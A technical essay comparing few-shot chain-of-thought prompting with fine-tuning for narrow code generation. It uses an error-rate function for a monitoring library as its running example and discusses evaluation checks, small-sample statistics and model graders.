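# Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting and fine-tuning for narrow technical generation: where each breaks down

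## What is being generated, and two ways to teach a model to do it

Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning both use examples to adapt a language model to a particular task. A language model is a program that continues a text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers set during training, and on the prompt, the text a user supplies with each request. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few examples in the prompt, each pairing an input with a correct output, and does not change the parameters. In fine-tuning, the user trains the model further on the examples, which changes the parameters to make the correct outputs more likely.

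Someone who needs one narrow kind of technical output often has 10 to 100 examples written by hand, which could go in a prompt or be used to fine-tune a model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) typically put 10 to 100 examples in a prompt, and described fine-tuning as using thousands to hundreds of thousands. OpenAI's guide to its training service, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets the minimum at 10 and reports improvements with 50 to 100.

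### A short request and an output that can be wrong

Consider a team that looks after a web service and measures it with a small library of its own code. A colleague types "error rate of a web service". The team wants back a one-sentence definition and a function that computes the quantity. Its specification, meaning the written requirements that the output must meet, is this:

> The code calculates the share of completed requests in a time window that returned status 500 to 599, calling only the house function `count(status_range, window)`. It returns a fraction from 0 to 1, or null if no request completed.

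A status is the three-digit code that a web server attaches to its answer. Codes from 500 to 599 report a failure on the server's side, and codes from 400 to 499 a fault in the request. The house function `count` returns the number of completed requests in the window whose status lies in the range, both ends included, and every completed request in this example has a status between 100 and 599. In JavaScript, a correct function is:

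```
function errorRate(window) {
  const total = count([100, 599], window);
  return total === 0 ? null : count([500, 599], window) / total;
}
```

The code is easy to write, but nearly every detail of it can be wrong. Returning a percentage instead of a fraction violates the specification. So does leaving out the test for zero, because JavaScript evaluates zero divided by zero to NaN ("not a number") instead of null. Without that test, the function still runs without an error and returns the right answer for every window with traffic. A call to `countErrors(window)` would fail immediately because the library has no such function. The sentence can also be wrong, and its errors are harder to notice. "The proportion of requests that go wrong" sounds like a definition, but it doesn't specify which requests belong in the total or what going wrong means.

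Engineers ask for this kind of output in practice. Prometheus, a widely used monitoring system, has its own query language, PromQL, and *PromCopilot* (2025) describes a system that turns plain-language questions about an online service into PromQL queries. Its error analysis attributes 45 errors to writing the query and 13 to the next largest cause, retrieving knowledge about the available metrics. The most common fault, with 22 cases, was a wrong label, which is a tag that a query uses to select data. *From Natural Language to PromQL* (2026) leaves less to the model. Its generator fills in templates according to the kind of question and metric, and a later step balances parentheses and makes sure that rate functions have a time range. These repairs make a query valid but don't ensure that it is the one the engineer needed.

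PromQL is a domain-specific language, a small programming or configuration language made for one kind of task. *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation* (Joel, Wu and Fard, 2024) gives Ansible, for configuring servers, and Verilog, for describing hardware, as other examples. It attributes models' weak performance on such languages to scarce data and to specialised syntax and meaning that general code datasets represent poorly. An in-house library poses a related difficulty, even when it is written in a familiar language. A model may have been trained on many public JavaScript files without ever seeing this team's `count`. *Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation* (Freire, Andaló and Detlefsen, 2026) describes the usual result as syntactically correct code that does not fit the intended library.

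### The same examples as a prompt and as training data

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, often the most probable, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This process generates a definition or a function one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Prompting changes that preceding text, while fine-tuning changes the parameters the model uses to compute the probabilities.

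Suppose that the team has written three worked examples. In a prompt they stand one after another below an instruction, and the new request follows in the same layout:

```
Write a one-sentence definition and a JavaScript function.
Call only count(status_range, window).

Request: number of completed requests
Reasoning: This is a count, so nothing is divided. Every
  completed request belongs in it, so the range is 100 to 599.
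Definition: The number of requests that completed in the time
  window.
Function:
  function completedRequests(window) {
    return count([100, 599], window);
  }

Request: redirect rate
Reasoning: A rate is a share of completed requests. Redirects
  have status 300 to 399. If no request completed, there is
  nothing to divide by, so the result is null.
Definition: The share of completed requests in the time window
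  that returned status 300 to 399, as a fraction from 0 to 1,
  or null if no request completed.
Function:
  function redirectRate(window) {
    const total = count([100, 599], window);
    return total === 0 ? null : count([300, 399], window) / total;
  }

Request: client error rate
Reasoning: A rate is a share of completed requests. Client
  errors have status 400 to 499. If no request completed, there
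  is nothing to divide by, so the result is null.
Definition: The share of completed requests in the time window
  that returned status 400 to 499, as a fraction from 0 to 1,
  or null if no request completed.
Function:
  function clientErrorRate(window) {
    const total = count([100, 599], window);
    return total === 0 ? null : count([400, 499], window) / total;
  }

Request: error rate of a web service
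Reasoning:
```

The model continues from the last line. After three repetitions of one pattern, it will probably produce a fourth, with some reasoning, a sentence that includes a time window, and a function that calls `count`. The reasoning lines are a chain of thought, meaning reasoning steps written out before the final output. Including them makes an ordinary few-shot prompt a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt. Because the reasoning comes before the code, the text already contains a choice of status range and a decision about the empty window when the model starts writing the function, and both can influence the tokens that follow.

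In-context learning means that a model adapts to a task using what is in its prompt, without any parameter update. It is unclear how much the model learns this way. Brown and colleagues chose the term to cover both learning a new task from the examples and recognising a pattern from training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, also notes that in-context learning need not involve learning a new task.

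A correct answer also does not reveal how the model used the examples. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model applies definitions given in the prompt or copies the nearest example. Each prompt defines word endings for four properties, for instance "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows three of the four combinations on invented words and asks for the missing one. For "big many wug", a model that applies the definitions writes "wug-or-nak", while a model that copies the nearest example, which combined big and one, writes "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six gave the copied answer at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the split, since Pythia-12B, with 12 billion parameters, copied, while Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion, applied the definitions.

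A model could make the same mistake with the prompt above. The example closest to "error rate" is "client error rate", and a model that copied it would return a working function that covers only statuses 400 to 499. Yang and colleagues tested invented word endings, which are very different from monitoring code, so the proportions they found don't estimate how often this would happen. But they do show that adapting to a prompt can amount to imitating its closest example.

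For fine-tuning, the team puts the same three examples into a file with one record per line. Shortened here, with the instruction and the middle of each output left out, the file looks like this:

```
{"input": "... number of completed requests", "output": "This is a count, ... }"}
{"input": "... redirect rate", "output": "A rate is a share ... }"}
{"input": "... client error rate", "output": "A rate is a share ... }"}
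```

Training services use different layouts. OpenAI requires each record to hold a user's message and the model's correct reply, and would reject this file for having fewer than ten lines. For each record, the training program computes the probability the model assigns to every token of the correct output, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable after that input. It usually goes through the whole file several times. The team can keep the reasoning in the output, so that the model learns to write it, or delete it and train on the definition and function alone.

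Each input should repeat the instruction, even if that looks wasteful. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, a model trained without the instruction has to learn entirely from demonstration and may need more examples, which is a serious problem for anyone with fewer than 100. In this case, without the instruction, the model would have to infer the rule about `count` from three functions that follow it.

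Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, liken prompting to an open-book exam and fine-tuning to a closed-book one. They drew example strings from an artificial grammar and used them to compare the two methods in 18 models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. For prompting, they put the examples, joined with separators, in front of a test string. For fine-tuning, they trained the model on the examples for 50 passes.

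### What remains afterwards

Few-shot prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so every request must include the examples again. Fine-tuning updates the parameters, after which the model can produce the house format from the instruction and a request without examples. The updated parameters also apply to every other request to that model.

A fine-tuned model is usable only as long as someone runs it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and will close it to the remaining active customers on January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will stay in service until OpenAI retires their base models. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes another service, for fine-tuning models of 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Most of these are open-weight models, whose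 parameters anyone may download. Whichever service a team uses, it can reuse its hand-written examples by putting them into a prompt for the next model or training that model on them.

A program can retrieve worked examples for each prompt by picking those most similar to the request. Freire and colleagues, for instance, converted each example in a large collection into a list of numbers representing its content, did the same with each request, and inserted the closest matches into the prompt. The model's parameters stay fixed, so this is still few-shot prompting. Retrieval helps most when the collection is too large to fit in the prompt. It also tends to show the model the example closest to the request, which is a risk if the model copies from it.

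### Where the methods came from

Fine-tuning was the standard way of fitting a language model to a task when Brown and colleagues published their work on GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 175 billion parameters, in 2020. They objected that it needed a lot of labelled data, and that a large model trained on a narrow dataset could fit it too closely and do badly on other data. They instead specified every task in the prompt and left GPT-3's parameters unchanged. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many examples as would fit in the prompt. The last score was higher than those of fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up. Brown and colleagues reported that many of the other few-shot results were only slightly worse than those of the best fine-tuned systems, though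 GPT-3 did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another. The prompt also limited the number of examples. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, and a hundred examples like the redirect rate above, at more than 100 tokens each, would have needed about five times that.

Few-shot prompting did poorly on problems that take several steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) replaced the input-output pairs in the prompt with triples of input, chain of thought and output. They wrote eight examples by hand and used them for almost all of their arithmetic tests. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, this more than doubled the success rate of the largest GPT and PaLM models (PaLM is a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters). On problems that need only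 one step, the gain was tiny or negative.

Two of their control experiments help explain why the method works. When the examples put the reasoning after the answer, performance fell to about the level of ordinary few-shot prompting. The same happened when a row of dots replaced the reasoning, which gave the model extra tokens to compute with but no steps to build on. The benefit therefore seems to depend on both the content of the steps and their position before the answer. Among 2022 models, it appeared only in those with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models from that year wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than without them.

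Meanwhile, fine-tuning GPT-3 separately for each task meant storing a new copy of all 175 billion parameters every time. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original parameters and trains only small matrices added alongside them. For GPT-3, this cut the file needed for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes and the memory for training to about a third. Quality matched or exceeded that of full fine-tuning on the models tested. One of the tasks was translating plain-language questions into database queries, which is close to the running example.

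LoRA has since become the usual choice. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* calls it the leading method of its kind, and Hugging Face's guide of the same name summarises the lab's finding that a well-configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. The size of the added part varies. Hu and colleagues could add as little as 0.01% of GPT-3's parameter count, whereas Freire and colleagues trained 50.4 million added parameters for a 1.3-billion-parameter code model, or nearly 4%.

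## How to tell whether the output is reliable

A team should decide how to count errors before choosing between prompting and fine-tuning. It can then score both methods with the same tests, instead of judging them by a few outputs that happen to look right.

### Turning the specification into checks

An output can satisfy one part of the error-rate specification and violate another. The specification becomes testable once the team splits it into checks with a yes-or-no answer:

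- The code parses.
- It calls no function except `count`.
- For a window with 200 completed requests, of which 10 returned status 503 and 20 returned status 404, it returns 0.05.
- It counts statuses 500 and 599 as errors, but not 499.
- For a window without completed requests, it returns null.
- The definition says which requests belong in the total.
- The definition says which statuses count as errors.

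Well-chosen numbers also help diagnose a failure. In the third check, a function that returns a percentage gives 5, and a copy of the client error rate gives 0.1.

The checks themselves can be broken. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, audited the tests that an earlier study had released for short Python tasks. The test files defined their assertions but never called them, so all 533 reference programs passed, as did 252 programs with known bugs. Once Farrag called the assertions, 507 reference programs passed and none of the buggy ones did. A team can catch this kind of mistake by confirming that a few deliberately wrong functions fail its checks.

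Results can be summarised as the average share of checks that an output passes or as the share of outputs that pass every check. *OctoBench* (2026) reports both for coding agents. The average helps to show which requirements cause problems, but the share of fully correct outputs is usually much lower. If a model meets each of five requirements 95% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all five in 0.95⁵ = 77% of outputs. With ten requirements, it meets them all in 60%. *SWE-IF* (2025) found a similarly steep drop on coding tasks, where most of the advanced models it tested scored below 50 once a task had three or more instructions. Real failures are rarely independent, so it's safer to count the fully correct outputs than to calculate their share from the individual pass rates. For five requirements at 95% each, the true share could be anywhere from 75%, if no output fails more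 than one check, to 95%, if the same outputs fail all five.

### Choosing the test inputs

A held-out test set consists of examples that the team keeps out of the prompt, the training data, and the revision process. If someone reads the test failures and rewrites the prompt to fix them, the prompt has been fitted to those examples, and the team needs new inputs to find out whether the revision works in general.

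The test set should include both inputs that resemble the worked examples and inputs that differ from them. Bassamzadeh and Methani (2024) did this in *Plan with Code* for a language that describes automated office workflows. They chose 10 functions, removed every workflow that used them from the training data, and scored 136 requests for those functions separately from 864 ordinary ones. The monitoring team could hold out a quantity such as "growth in traffic since the previous window", which needs two windows and has no counterpart among the examples.

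A reworded request is not an independent test, because a model that misunderstands the original will probably misunderstand its paraphrases too. In *SLM Finetuning for Natural Language to Domain Specific Code Generation in Production*, Nair, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2026) had four test requests for one customer's workflows and paraphrased them into 16. According to *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), such grouping multiplies the number of items needed by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the group size and r is the correlation of results within a group. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so 16 paraphrased requests provide as much evidence as about six independent ones, or as four if the paraphrases in each group always succeed or fail together.

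A team with only 20 examples may not want to set any aside for testing. Cross-validation lets it use every example for both teaching and testing, in different rounds. The team divides the examples into five groups of four, builds the prompt or fine-tunes a model on 16, and tests on the other four. It repeats this until each group has been the test set once, which for fine-tuning means five training runs. Paraphrases of one request must stay in the same group. The 20 results estimate how well the method works with 16 examples, and a final version that uses all 20 may do a little better. The results are not fully independent, because any two rounds share 12 of their 16 teaching examples. If the team tries many prompts and keeps the one that scores highest, that score will be partly luck.

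### What the common measures count

The parse-failure rate is the fraction of outputs that the language's parser rejects. A missing bracket raises this rate, but a call to the nonexistent function `countErrors` doesn't, because the call is valid JavaScript syntax and fails only when it runs.

The invented-name rate is the share of outputs that use a function, parameter or term missing from the library. Bassamzadeh and Methani calculate it only over outputs that parse. If 20 of 100 outputs fail to parse and 8 of the other 80 contain an invented name, the rate is 10%, and 72 outputs have neither fault. Neither the parse-failure rate nor the invented-name rate detects a real name used in the wrong place.

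Pass@1 is the share of tasks on which a single generated program passes all the tests. It is the only measure in this group that requires running the code, and its reliability depends on how well the tests catch bugs. When Farrag ran known buggy programs against the tests released with them, 12 of 164 passed in one collection and 35 of 40 in another. An error-rate function without the check for zero would also pass, unless one of the tests used an empty window.

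Definitions can't be run, so people often score them by embedding similarity. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors a and b:

```
similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)
```

A similarity score near 1 means that the vectors point in almost the same direction. This mostly reflects a shared topic, as *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out, and the score can miss a negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which two sentences that differed only in "may" and "may very well" had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) warns that "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" can also score as similar. A definition that gives the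 range as 400 to 499 instead of 500 to 599 would pose a comparable problem. The score is no more reliable for code, where Freire and colleagues saw similarity rise while Pass@1 fell.

For workflows, Bassamzadeh and Methani and Nair and colleagues reduce each program to its ordered list of actions. They then find the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of actions that occurs in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed:

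```
similarity = length of LCS / length of the longer list
```

Suppose that the reference workflow and the model's output are these:

```
reference: trigger, get item, check status, send email
output:    trigger, get item, send email, check status
```

The longest common subsequence has three actions, for instance trigger, get item and send email, so the output scores 3/4 even though it sends the email before the check that should have decided whether to send it. An output without the check would also score 3/4, while a correct workflow with a harmless logging step added would score 4/5. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not fully capture changes in the order of valid actions.

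The comparison also ignores each action's arguments. In the monitoring example, the correct function and the copy of the client error rate both call `count` twice, so a score based on their calls would be a perfect 1. The copy also parses and contains no invented names, so only a test on a window with the right mix of statuses shows that it is wrong.

All these measures score the text a model generates, whereas Ghosh and colleagues' discriminative test checks whether the model gives valid strings a higher probability than invalid ones.

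### What twelve test inputs can establish

If one of 12 outputs fails, the observed failure rate is 8.3%, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates compatible with that result, runs from about 0.2% to 38%. If none of the 12 fail, the interval still reaches about 26%. A model that fails on 26% of all inputs would produce 12 outputs without a failure about 3% of the time, which is unlikely but not enough to rule out that rate.

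These figures come from the exact method of Clopper and Pearson. The more familiar formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable on small samples. For one failure in 12 it gives −7% to 24%, and for no failures it gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test sets of 3 to 100 items and found that the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate too rarely, only 92.5% of the time even with 100 items. They consider the exact method somewhat too cautious and recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one. The uncertainty is still large with either, and Wilson's interval for one failure in 12 is 1.5% to 35%.

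If a method has no failures on n test inputs, the upper end of the exact 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). Bringing that below 5% takes 72 inputs. A small test set is more useful for rejecting a bad method, since with nine failures in 12 inputs the lower end of the interval is above 42%.

### Repeated samples and paired comparisons

The same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because the software often picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. *Bank-World* (2026) gave models 25 banking tasks and eight attempts at each. In one setting, a Gemini model succeeded at least once on 19 tasks (a pass@8 of 76%) but didn't succeed all eight times on any (a pass^8 of zero). Pass@8 is of little use to someone who receives a single answer and has no way to test it.

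Several samples per input reduce this noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score over n inputs into two parts:

```
variance = (variance between inputs
            + average variance within an input / K) / n
```

In Miller's example, where the inputs range evenly from impossible to trivial, raising the number of samples per input, K, from one to two cuts the variance by a third, and raising it to four cuts it by half. More samples can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the differences between inputs remain. With four samples on each of 12 inputs, the team should therefore average the four results for each input and treat the averages as 12 observations, rather than treat the 48 results as independent tests. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, just to steady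 the scores, because this changes the behaviour being measured.

To compare a prompt with a fine-tuned model, the team should run both on the same inputs and look at the difference on each. Some inputs are hard for both methods, and pairing the results cancels out that shared difficulty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the benefit for HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. At the usual 5% significance level, an unpaired comparison of two typical models can detect only differences of at least 11 percentage points. Pairing lowers that threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated samples lowers it to between 2 and 4.

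A very small test set is unreliable, however, even when both methods are tested on the same inputs. With one output per input, only the inputs on which exactly one method fails help show which is better. If two equally good methods disagree on five inputs, all five will favour the same method 6.25% of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% requires six disagreements in the same direction, which is half of a 12-input test set.

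### Human and model graders

Someone still has to decide whether a definition is correct. Human graders should not know which method produced it, and two of them should independently grade some of the same outputs to show how settled the answer is. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, found that three markers agreed unanimously on 76.7% of 1,151 physics questions, most of them worth one or two marks. Five markers who graded short physics essays barely agreed on how to rank them, with an average rank correlation of 0.054. A narrow question, such as whether the definition names the right status range, is more like the physics questions than the essays.

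Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Language models can agree with expert graders about as well as experts agree with each other, as measured by kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers professional reasoning, the better model graders had a kappa of about 0.60 with experts, compared with 0.59 between two experts. Model graders in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reached 0.77 to 0.84, within the range for pairs of humans. Technical correctness may be harder to grade than these averages suggest. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored research ideas on six dimensions and agreed with experts as closely as they agreed with one another on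 every dimension except soundness.

A language model grades answers much more reliably when it has a reference answer. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) tested graders on 4,530 answers about solar cells, using a database to compute the truth. Claude Opus 5.5 had a kappa of 0.98 when it saw the correct answer and 0.56 when it saw only the question and the response. Two small open-weight models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, were close to chance without the correct answer. Giving Opus the retrieved source passages instead of the correct answer barely helped. It rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted 9% of the wrong ones, but these errors nearly cancelled out, so it reported that 20.8% of the answers were right when the true figure was 20.4%. A wrong reference can also make grading worse than having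 none. In the physics study, Claude Opus 4.5 was off by an average of 12% of the available marks without a solution, 6.5% with a correct one and 25% with a false one.

Estimates of how often models reject correct code have changed quickly. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o, whether programs met written requirements. On average, the models rejected 42% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 61% when they also had to explain and fix the fault. Farrag repeated the study in November 2026 with six newer models and audited programs, and found rates of 10.6% and 16.0%. Some of the rejected programs were in fact wrong, and with corrected labels the rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%. The models accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs.

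That last figure is probably too optimistic for a team that uses a model to grade model output. Most of Farrag's bugs were planted in short programs. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), gpt5.3-codex graded its own formal specifications and accepted 49 of the 191 that test cases had shown to be wrong. A model that misreads a requirement when writing a specification may well make the same mistake when grading it.

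Adding more model graders is not a reliable remedy. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) rewrote the parts of a grading guide that five models disagreed on. On one of three datasets, the models then agreed more with one another but not with human experts. A team needs to compare its grader's decisions with human labels, and count wrong outputs accepted separately from correct outputs rejected. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, recommends doing this for every line of the checklist. When grading short science answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 10.4% of missing points as present and 0.1% of present points as missing. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so those five would be the obvious ones to rewrite first.

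## Writing a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt, and how it fails

The three-example prompt shown earlier for the monitoring library instructs the model to write a definition and a function that calls only `count`. The model has to infer from the examples that a rate is a fraction, which requests belong in the total, and what to return for an empty window. A better prompt states these rules, shows how they apply, and includes reasoning that goes through them one at a time.

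### Building the prompt

Start with the specification. The team already has most of the text, because it needed the same requirements to write its checks. This version covers any quantity, and adds a rule for requests that the library can't answer:

```
Write a one-sentence definition and a JavaScript function for the
requested quantity.
- Call only count(status_range, window). It returns the number of
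  completed requests whose status lies in the range, ends included.
- The total for a rate is all completed requests, status 100 to 599.
- Return a rate as a fraction from 0 to 1, or null if no request
  completed. Return a count as a whole number, which may be 0.
- If count cannot supply the quantity, write "not available"
  instead of a function.
```

OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide puts instructions first, then examples, then material that changes between requests. Keeping the unchanging text at the beginning also saves money, because the service can reuse its earlier processing of it.

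Next, choose examples for the rules they show. Each rule needs an example where it applies and, if possible, a similar one where it doesn't:

| Rule | Applies to | Does not apply to |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by all completed requests | error rate | number of completed requests |
| Return null for an empty window | error rate | number of completed requests (returns 0) |
| Count status 500 to 599 | error rate | client error rate (400 to 499) |
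| Write a function | all of the above | average response time ("not available") |

Four examples cover the table, but every status range in them starts at a round hundred and ends in 99, which the specification doesn't require. A fifth example, "Share of rate-limited requests", can break that pattern. It depends on a single status, 429, which a server returns to a client that has sent too many requests, so the correct call is `count([429, 429], window)`.

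Then write the reasoning. Each line should settle one decision that the code depends on. Here is the full worked example for the error rate, which the team can no longer use as a test request once it is in the prompt:

```
Request: error rate of a web service
Reasoning:
  Kind: a rate, so a share of a total.
  Total: all completed requests, status 100 to 599.
  Counted: failures on the server's side, status 500 to 599.
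    Status 400 to 499 is a fault in the request, so leave it out.
  Scale: a fraction from 0 to 1, so do not multiply by 100.
  Empty window: the total is 0, so return null before dividing.
  Calls: count is enough.
Definition: The share of completed requests in the time window
  that returned status 500 to 599, as a fraction from 0 to 1, or
  null if no request completed.
Function:
  function errorRate(window) {
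    const total = count([100, 599], window);
    return total === 0 ? null : count([500, 599], window) / total;
  }
```

A true sentence such as "error rates are an important sign of a service's health" wouldn't help to decide anything in the function.

The labels should be the same in every example so that a program can find the definition and the function in the output. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends wrapping each example in tags to separate it from the instructions. Many services can also force the output to follow a schema, such as one with separate fields for the definition and the function. This guarantees that both fields exist, but the function can still be wrong.

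Anthropic used to recommend three to five examples and promised better performance with more. Its current guide mentions only "a few well-crafted examples". The team can decide how many to use by scoring the specification alone, then with one example, then with all five. The version without examples matters most here, since the team can't tell whether the examples help at all without it.

A narrow task usually suits a fixed set of examples. Retrieving examples for each request isn't necessary to save space, because even 100 examples of 200 tokens each come to 20,000 tokens, and OpenAI's guide gives context windows (the most text a model can take in at once) of roughly 100,000 to a million tokens. Retrieval is worth testing if the requests fall into several distinct kinds, but the team should still keep the examples of rare rules in every prompt, because a similarity search may miss them.

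### How the reasoning affects the code

Once the model has written "Counted: failures on the server's side, status 500 to 599", the numbers 500 and 599 become much more likely in the call that follows. The reasoning repeats a requirement from the top of the prompt just before the model has to use it. This also fits what Wei and colleagues found, that reasoning placed after the answer didn't help.

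If the reasoning never mentions the empty window, the model has to pick up the check for zero from the specification or the examples. It may still do so, but the reasoning has contributed nothing. The reasoning can also mention the requirement and the code can still violate it:

```
  Empty window: the total is 0, so return null before dividing.
  ...
  function errorRate(window) {
    return count([500, 599], window) / count([100, 599], window);
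  }
```

The line about null makes a correct function more likely, but nothing in the generation process prevents the model from writing the simpler one, which returns NaN for an empty window.

Many current models are reasoning models, which produce a chain of thought before every answer, or before the harder ones, without being asked. In Claude Fable 5.2, for example, this can't be turned off. Anthropic now treats a request for written-out reasoning as a fallback for when built-in reasoning is off, and warns that some models may decline the request. This reverses its earlier advice to put sample reasoning inside the examples in special tags. In its current guide, Anthropic suggests presenting each example as a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer, and reports that such examples shape the model's own reasoning.

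For these models, the team can turn the reasoning lines into a short method and keep the definition before the function. A good definition already specifies the total, the status range, the scale and the result for an empty window, so writing it first makes the model put most of the requirements right before the code.

### What examples add for recent models

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether examples with reasoning still improve a model's answers. They used Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion, and several others of 2 to 9 billion. They tested the models on the 1,319 school-level problems in GSM8K and the 5,000 competition problems in MATH. Every prompt, with or without examples, included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

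Eight examples raised scores on GSM8K mainly by teaching the models to end with the answer. The standard scoring program took the last number in the output as the answer, even if the model had boxed a different number. When Cheng and colleagues scored the boxed number instead, the prompt without examples scored higher than all the others. The examples even helped somewhat with "xxx" in place of the question and the reasoning, as long as the phrase "So the answer is" remained. A team can also mistake better formatting for better answers if its scoring program requires a format that only the examples show.

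With the scoring corrected, Cheng and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing eight examples. Most results were no better than those without examples. Four or six examples occasionally gained about 0.2 percentage points on GSM8K, or fewer than three problems. Examples written by stronger models did a little better, and on MATH, six from Qwen2.5-Max raised Qwen2.5-72B above its score without examples. Examples clearly helped only weak or old models, such as Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without any.

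Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples. When they replaced half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX", accuracy barely fell in most settings. But "ignore" seems too strong given their own error counts. Llama-3.1-8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong both times. The model always chose the most probable token, so random sampling doesn't explain the difference. The examples changed many individual answers but left the total number of errors almost the same.

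Examples can harm the performance of reasoning models. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested such models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Adding examples with long reasoning lowered scores considerably, even though the examples were relevant to each problem. Scores also fell when models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning were given examples with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

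### Conventions the model has never seen

These results come mostly from mathematics, where the models already know the methods. Cheng and colleagues suspect that examples have become redundant because training data now contains so much similar reasoning. That can't be true of `count`, which exists only in a private library. The prompt has to supply its name, its arguments and the rules for using it, through either an example or a written rule.

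Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, provide a closer comparison. They asked Llama models to label sentences from messages between patients and clinicians, using a specialised scheme of 9 codes and 38 sub-codes, and to quote the words that justified each label. They compared a plain instruction with a detailed one, which explained how to tell similar labels apart, required word-for-word quotes, set out four reasoning steps and ended with a checklist. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of outputs that are correct with the share of correct answers found, on a scale from 0 to 100:

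| Prompt | 8B, codes | 8B, quotes | 70B, codes | 70B, quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no example | 0.0 | 42.7 | 64.5 | 71.0 |
| Plain, one example | 51.1 | 36.4 | 64.6 | 66.9 |
| Detailed, no example | 52.8 | 65.7 | 68.9 | 84.7 |
| Detailed, one example | 55.0 | 59.0 | 69.6 | 82.3 |
| Detailed, two examples | 60.0 | 59.2 | 71.0 | 83.7 |

A single example was enough to get the 8-billion-parameter model to use the codes. But it didn't teach either model to quote correctly, and quote scores fell when it was added. The detailed instruction raised them by 14 to 23 points. The scoring was lenient and accepted any quote that contained the reference quote, lay within it or overlapped substantially with it. Because the detailed instruction changed several things at once, the comparison can't show how much its reasoning steps contributed.

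Smaller models depended more on examples. With the plain instruction, one example raised the 3-billion-parameter model's quote score from 15.7 to 32.5. The 1-billion-parameter model's code score fell from 27.6 to 24.7 with the detailed instruction alone, but reached 35.4 with the detailed instruction and two examples. Fodeh and colleagues list the same scores throughout for the plain instruction with two examples as for the plain instruction with none, probably because of a copying error, so the gains they report over the two-example version are unreliable.

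This suggests that the monitoring team should write down every rule, even if an example already shows it. Suppose a colleague asks for the average response time, and the prompt contains neither the "not available" rule nor an example of it. Every example ends with a function, so the model will probably write one too, and it may invent a name such as `averageTime(window)`. When an output fails a check during development, the team should first find and add the missing rule, then add an example if the failure continues.

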